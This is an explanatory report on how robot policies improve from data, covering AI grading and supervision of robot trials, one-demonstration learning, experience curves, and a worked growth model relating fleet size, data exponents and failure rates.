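Judging attempts is hard to hand over to AI. Leet's team had Astra grade every trial from video, including its own attempts, but in one of Galbot's tests Astra declared an egg upright while it lay on its side. An error like that would label a failure as a success in the training data. Agents also have to work out why an attempt failed. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found in about 28,000 simulated trials that this ability strongly affected whether agents improved their policies.

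AI can also choose what the robot practises. *Physical AI* presents a system in which one model describes the scene, another proposes tasks, and written rules remove any that are unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities.

Advanced AI can also replace some of the people who record demonstrations. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy trained on 40 human demonstrations per task with one trained on 20 human demonstrations and 20 made by Astra. Each policy succeeded in 41 of 80 trials. How much Astra's demonstrations contributed depends on how well a policy trained on only the 20 human ones would have done. Some of Astra's recordings took over 100 minutes, but that matters less if robots can record overnight without staff.

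For remote rescue, current models seem to work better when they supervise constantly than when they have to decide when to step in. Wu and colleagues let Astra, a general model, choose at each step whether to act or leave the movement to a robot policy. Astra left it to the policy too often, and success fell from 90% to 58%. When Astra adjusted every movement the policy proposed, success rose to 97%. Constant supervision takes more compute, however, because the general model has to run the whole time.

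None of these experiments had AI design a better robot. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms so that fingers don't have to grip them. AI could produce such designs quickly, but durability tests would still take time. If a hand has to survive ten million grips, testing it at one grip a second takes 116 days. Engineers can test many designs at once. They can also use heavier loads to wear them out sooner, but then they have to check that the faster test predicts ordinary wear.

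### Learning a task from one demonstration

GEN-1.5, a model Generalist announced in August 2026, needs little data to attempt a new task. The company tested it on ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and no further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. With five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) and ten small training updates, it reached 83%.

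This could make the cold start much easier for each new job, although a robot with an 83% success rate still fails about one time in six. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) adds that a demonstration shows exactly how to move, which is hard to put into words. The demonstration can come from a simulator, so an AI might be able to make it without a person or a robot.

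The result is much weaker evidence about how much data robots need in total. GEN-1.5 had been training for over eight months, and even its predecessor had over half a million hours of recordings. Generalist says learning a new task this way is like "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". It didn't deliberately add the ten tasks to the training data, but recordings from homes and factories may well have included many jars. The company doesn't give the total hours used for GEN-1.5, and it says it can't yet see where the benefits of more training will level off.

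When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single demonstration in 340 matched trials, its overall success rate fell. The two models received demonstrations in different forms, but the contrast suggests that learning a movement from one example depends on already having a lot of physical experience. That favours Davidson and Hadshar's view over Binder's, at least for today's models.

### A better learner on the same curve

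Suppose AI learns ten times as much as human engineers from each robot built. You might expect every doubling of production to cut costs by more than before. Davidson has replied to this idea that the experience curve would shift once and then keep its old slope. In terms of Wright's law,

cost = a × (10X)^(−b) = 10^(−b) × aX^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20%, 10^(−b) is about 0.48, so costs see a one-time drop of about half, and each later doubling still cuts them by 20%. In Davidson's example, if human engineers would get the robot doubling time down to a month at 100 billion robots, AI would do so at 10 billion.

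The shift might come only after a few doublings, because AI may not be able to learn much more from robots that people have already built. Until then, the curve would look steeper than it is.

If AI learns ten times as much from each recorded hour of training data, errors fall by a factor of 10^α, where α is the data exponent. That is a 68% reduction if α is 0.5, but only 21% if α is 0.1.

The experience curve would stay steeper only if AI's advantage over people kept growing. To raise the learning rate from 20% to 30%, AI would have to learn about 60 times as much per robot as people would once cumulative production had grown a thousandfold, and about 4,000 times as much once it had grown a millionfold. AI's advantage could keep growing if human engineers eventually ran out of improvements and AI didn't. Davidson also accepts that AI might invent much better ways of doing research, as people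 did with the scientific method. Several such advances in a row would be hard to distinguish from a steeper curve.

The data exponent, α, may be easier to change. In the simulated peg experiments, α was much lower for tight fits, but a wrist camera and cleaner demonstrations both made tighter fits possible. If AI can improve sensors and demonstrations in the same way, it could raise α for difficult assembly work, so each later doubling of the data would reduce errors more.

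## A growth model of robots, data and capability

A higher α helps only as fast as the data double, and the data double only as fast as companies build and deploy robots. Published forecasts of robot growth, including Binder, Forethought and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take the robots' skill as given, so they have no term for experience. Economists have modelled the data loop, but mostly for online services and AI software.

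### Diminishing returns in economic models

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that improve their products with customer data. In each period, all the customers buy from one firm, and that firm's product improves in the next period, up to a limit. The leader's advantage therefore tends to grow. But a newcomer with less data can still win if it has more left to learn, because its future improvements can justify a low price now.

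The limit depends on the product. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright point out that a smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, so Nest, which made the first one, now has strong competitors. A driver-assistance system needs far more data to get from 99% accuracy to 99.99% than to reach 90%, but that last gain may provide most of the value because mistakes can kill. Each extra hour of data can therefore improve accuracy less than the hour before it but be worth more money. The same is true of a robot that customers won't accept below 99.9% accuracy.

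*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) finds that returns to data increase at first and diminish later. In the model, a firm tries to predict the best way to make its product, which keeps changing. Producing more gives the firm more data, which improves its predictions and its product, and the better product is worth producing in larger quantities. A firm with little data can get stuck, because its product is too poor to be worth making in quantity. It may have to sell at a loss for a while, as Amazon did in its early years.

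The trap is worst for a single newcomer competing with firms that already have data. If every firm is short of data, good products are scarce and prices are high, which encourages production. A robot maker looks more like the single newcomer, since its robots compete with people who already know the job.

In the long run, returns to data diminish because a prediction can't be better than perfect and some events are random. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that data can't sustain growth by itself, but it could if firms used it to invent new technology.

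*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) also models data that go stale. An AI company's useful data grow as customers use its model and shrink as customers' questions change. The paper derives a threshold for the strength of this flywheel, below which several firms share the market and above which one firm takes all of it. The threshold concerns how firms divide the market, so it doesn't give the speed at which the industry as a whole improves.

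### The closest published model

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) comes closest to modeling the whole robot loop. Its economy consists of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Doing a task produces data about it, and a machine's productivity at the task is proportional to the data raised to a power η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, doubling the data makes the machine 15% more productive.

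With a fixed stock of machines, automation may start quickly but finishes slowly. Unless tasks can easily replace one another, the share that people do eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. With η at 0.2, this is t^(−1/4), so cutting the human share to a tenth takes 10,000 times as long. If people can also save and buy more machines, the result changes completely, and output becomes infinite in a finite time. Steeply diminishing returns to data don't prevent this, because more machines produce more data and better machines pay for more machines.

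That conclusion depends on how errors affect output. Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity is the reciprocal of a model's prediction error, raised to some power, and they call the assumption "substantial". Under it, a machine can become a thousand times as productive by making fewer mistakes. That may be true of software that searches for new drugs, but a robot that already succeeds at most attempts can increase its output only a little by failing less often.

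They also describe a version with a cold start, in which machines need a minimum amount of data before they can do a task at all. They think human labelling and workplace recording will probably get machines past this stage.

### Adding data to robot growth

The model below is this reference's own illustration. Its purpose is to show which quantities matter most, and its dates aren't forecasts. The number of robots, N, grows at a constant rate g from a starting number N₀:

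N = N₀ × e^(gt)

The doubling time T is 0.69/g. Each working robot records h hours a year, a share u of the robots are at work, and a fraction v of the recorded hours improves the policy. Useful data, D, therefore accumulate at the rate

dD/dt = h × u × v × N

and the failure rate f is proportional to D^(−α).

After several doublings, most of the data are recent, and D grows at the same rate as the fleet. The failure rate then falls in proportion to e^(−αgt). It reaches a tenth of its earlier value when αgt equals ln 10, which gives

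time for a tenfold fall in failures = 3.32 × T / α

The last column of the table gives the time if only failures teach the robots anything.

| α | Growth in data needed | Years if T is 1 year | Years if only failures teach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2,200-fold | 11 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 6.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 10-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The quantities h, u and v don't appear in the formula. If they stay constant, a fleet with a useful fraction of 1% improves at the same percentage rate as one with a useful fraction of 100%, but it is 6.6 doublings behind, because 2^6.6 is about 100.

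The fleet has to grow, though. A fleet of constant size adds the same amount of data every year, so with α at 0.5, its total running time has to increase 100-fold to cut failures tenfold. This is why automation finishes so slowly when Farboodi and colleagues hold the stock of machines fixed.

Physical limits can also end the improvement. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 robots fails 10% of the time and customers want 0.1%. The fleet would have to grow to a billion robots if α is 0.5, and to about 460 billion, or more than 50 for every person alive, if α is 0.3. So when α is low, reaching the target requires a better way of learning, however fast factories can make robots.

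### When only failures teach

A policy that has mastered the routine part of a job may learn only from what goes wrong. Useful data then accumulate in proportion to the number of failures:

dD/dt = h × u × v × f × N

Since f is proportional to D^(−α), moving it to the left side gives D^α × dD/dt proportional to e^(gt). Integrating both sides shows that D^(1+α) grows like e^(gt), so D grows like e^(gt/(1+α)), and the failure rate falls like

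e^(−gt × α/(1+α))

The effective data exponent shrinks from α to α/(1+α). If α is 0.5, the effective exponent is one-third, and a tenfold improvement takes 10 years instead of 6.6.

The extra time is 3.32T for any α, because 3.32T(1+α)/α equals 3.32T/α + 3.32T. The fleet grows tenfold in that time, which makes up for each robot failing a tenth as often. Even a perfect learner would need at least 3.32T, because rare failures would still take time to happen.

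But failures don't run out while the fleet keeps growing. With T at one year and α at 0.5, the total number of failures rises by 59% a year even as each robot becomes more reliable.

### How much a better learner saves

Suppose a new training method lets robots learn as much from one hour of data as they learned from k hours with the old method. This multiplies the effective amount of data by k, which would otherwise have taken the fleet log₂k doublings. A tenfold gain saves 3.3 doublings and a thousandfold gain saves 10.

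The time this saves depends on how quickly the number of robots doubles. A tenfold gain saves 3.3 years if robots double yearly, but only 10 months if they double every three months. Better learning methods therefore save the most time when robot manufacturing scales up slowly.

If methods keep improving rather than improve only once, their growth rate adds to the fleet's. When learning efficiency and the number of robots each double every year, effective data double every six months, and the 6.6-year case takes 3.3 years.

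### A billion useful hours

Some jobs may be closed to robots until the policy reaches a certain standard. If that takes D* useful hours and the fleet starts with none, the waiting time is

t = T × log₂(1 + 0.69 × D* / (h × u × v × N₀ × T))

Suppose that 100,000 robots each work 3,000 hours a year and that the job needs a billion useful hours, ten times what the head of AgiBot's data subsidiary thinks developers need for common tasks.

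| Doubling time | Useful fraction | Years to a billion useful hours | Robots by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No growth | 100% | 3.3 | 100,000 |
| No growth | 1% | 333 | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1.7 | 330,000 |
| 1 year | 10% | 4.6 | 2.4 million |
| 1 year | 1% | 7.9 | 23 million |
| 3 months | 1% | 2.5 | 93 million |

The useful fraction matters much less when the fleet is growing. Cutting it from 100% to 1% multiplies the waiting time by 100 for a constant fleet, but by less than five for a fleet that doubles every year. The number of useful hours required matters just as much as the useful fraction. If ten million useful hours were enough, a fleet with a useful fraction of 1% would need only 1.7 years.

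Doubling every three months brings the date forward by more than five years, but it takes four times as many robots because each has had less time to record data. In both of the 1% cases with growth, companies would have to buy tens of millions of robots before the robots could do the job in question. They would do that only if the robots were profitable at easier jobs and experience from those jobs helped with the harder one.

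### Letting reliability decide how many robots work

So far, the fleet has grown regardless of how well the robots perform. To close the loop, let the share at work, u, depend on the failure rate, and let the robots' earnings pay for new robots:

dN/dt = (r × u(f) − w) × N

dD/dt = h × u(f) × v × N

Here r is the number of new robots that a working robot's earnings can buy in a year, where the price of each new robot includes its share of factory costs, and w is the fraction of the fleet that wears out each year. The growth rate g is now r × u − w, so it also depends on the failure rate.

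For a numerical example, suppose a third of the robots wear out each year and r is 1.03. If every robot has work, the fleet doubles in a year. Suppose also that half the robots find work at a failure rate of 5%, and that in general

u = 1 / (1 + f/5%)

This means 20% of robots have work when they fail 20% of the time, and 83% have work when they fail 1% of the time. The fleet breaks even when 32% of robots have work, which happens at a failure rate of 10.4%.

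The table shows how long the robots take to go from a 20% failure rate to 1% if they start with one million useful hours of data, a tenth of what they record is useful, and α is 0.5. In the last column, outside investors pay to double the fleet every year, even if the robots earn nothing.

| Starting fleet | Years if the fleet pays for itself | Years if investors keep it doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
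| 1,000 | Never | 10 |
| 2,500 | About 100 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 6.7 | 3.8 |

The fleet of 1,000 robots stalls because its robots wear out faster than its earnings can replace them, and its failure rate never falls below 16%. In this example, a self-financed fleet has to start with about 2,000 robots to avoid stalling. In general, a fleet stalls if r × u is less than w and the robots wear out before their data bring the failure rate down to the break-even point. A stalled fleet is the robot equivalent of Farboodi and Veldkamp's data-poor firm.

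Starting with ten times as many robots would save 3.3 years in the simpler model with yearly doubling. In this model, starting with 100,000 instead of 10,000 saves 17 years, because a small fleet spends a long time with most of its robots idle. Outside money has a similar effect, cutting the time from 24 years to 7 for a fleet that starts with 10,000, although investors have to support the fleet until it reaches about 1.3 million robots.

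Above the break-even point, growth accelerates as long as r × u is greater than w and each fall in failures puts more robots to work or raises what each one earns. The fleet of 10,000 shrinks for nearly four years, then grows slowly, then faster. Its doubling time drops from 3.8 years when robots fail 5% of the time to 1.3 years when they fail 1%.

The acceleration ends when nearly all the robots have work. Growth then becomes steady because u can't exceed 1, and the fleet doubles every year. This happens whenever r × u is greater than w and better reliability no longer adds to earnings. The failure rate still falls by a constant percentage each year, as in the simpler model, but no longer affects the fleet's growth.

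Lasting acceleration would require earnings per robot to keep rising as failures fell. If earnings were proportional to 1/f, as *Data-Driven Automation* assumes productivity is, the number of robots would become infinite in about four years. This calculation sets α to 0.5, ignores wear, and starts with a one-year doubling time and about two years' worth of fleet data. But if earnings are proportional to successful attempts, cutting the failure rate from 10% to zero raises them by only 11%.

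The truth probably lies between these two cases until robots can do every job without helpers. After that, further acceleration would have to come from cheaper robots.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that when AI systems improve their successors, each generation may take some minimum time. Growth would speed up until generations took only that long, continue at a fast but constant rate, and finally level off. The time needed to build and equip a factory could set the same kind of minimum for robots.

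### What would stop data from being the constraint

A new factory takes one or two years to build. If robots could become ten times as reliable within two years, companies would be waiting for factories and parts rather than for data. The table shows what each quantity would have to be for robots to improve that quickly. Except where noted, it assumes a one-year doubling time, an α of 0.5 and a fleet that keeps growing whatever its failure rate. The rows on useful data start from 100,000 robots working 3,000 hours a year.

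| Quantity | Value needed | Best measured value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data exponent, α | 1.7 or more | 0.7 to 1.2 for packing a phone; roughly 0.5 for new places and objects; 0.19 for a tight fit in simulation |
| Robot doubling time, T | 3.6 months or less | 6 months for yearly output of humanoids; 6 years for the stock of all robots |
| Gain in learning efficiency, k | 25-fold | More than 10-fold in robot demonstrations, from adding human video, in simulation |
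| Useful fraction, v | 8% if the job needs 100 million useful hours; 77% if it needs a billion | None for a working arm; 61% of a library robot's photographs passed its check, but the early ones gave most of the benefit |
| Useful hours needed, D* | 13 million or fewer if 1% of hours are useful | Estimates from 10 million to 100 million, none of them tested |
| Share at work, u | Over 32% for a fleet that pays for itself, in the example above | No reliable count; most humanoids go to research, training and data collection |
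| If only failures teach | T of 2.4 months or less | No measurement |

The six-month figure comes from Denain and Rivière, who estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The six-year figure comes from Forethought. The upper value for phone packing comes from the fall in failures between 16 and 96 robots, and part of that fall could be due to chance.

The best measured values of α and T would be good enough only in combination. With a six-month doubling time and an α of 1.2, failures would fall tenfold in about a year and a half. That would require every important job to be as easy to learn as packing one phone into one box, and a young industry's growth rate to continue for years. With the same doubling time but an α of 0.19, the improvement would take almost nine years.

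If only failures teach and robots double yearly, no value of α is high enough, since even a perfect learner needs 3.3 years.

### What the model leaves out

Real robots have a separate failure rate for each job, and splitting a fleet evenly among 1,000 unrelated jobs would put each job about ten doublings of data behind. Farboodi and colleagues show that machines eventually take over every task if each task's data help all the others, directly or through a chain of related tasks. But strong data sharing among tasks that machines already do can delay automation of the rest, because it makes machines more valuable where they already work. Similarly, profitable warehouse robots could keep manufacturers from developing robots for repair work.

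The failure rate may also have a floor. *Teach and Grow* proposes a law with one floor for error on future tasks and another for human teaching, but nobody has tested it. If worn gears cause one failure in 200, a better policy alone can't satisfy a customer who demands one in 1,000, and the fleet could stop growing even with plenty of data.

Old recordings lose value when robots, products or workplaces change. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* subtracts a fixed share of the data stock each year. If that share is 30% and the fleet doubles yearly, the loss delays the fleet's progress by about six months but doesn't slow its later improvement. A fleet of constant size would stop improving once it lost data as fast as it recorded new data. The share lost could also rise as data accumulates, as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, where a firm with more knowledge loses a larger fraction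 of it.

Retraining takes time as well. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), which plans the infrastructure for a fleet of 120 robots, assumes a new model every 30 days. If the fleet doubles every year and α is 0.5, a one-month delay raises the failure rate by only about 3%. If the fleet doubled every month, the same delay would leave the model with half as much training data.

The model also leaves out people. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the gains from human corrections may have levelled off in larger fleets because people could monitor only so many robots. If the number of supervisors can't double as fast as the number of robots, the useful fraction will fall as the fleet grows.

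Finally, the formula for a tenfold fall in failures counts only data from the fleet. A developer that already has a huge collection of human video, or AI that controls robots well, starts with a lower failure rate. That rate will change little until the fleet's data are large relative to what the developer started with. If α is 0.5, a fleet that adds useful data equal to 10% of the developer's existing stock cuts failures by less than 5%. The fleet can still grow quickly, because its robots are good enough to sell from the start.
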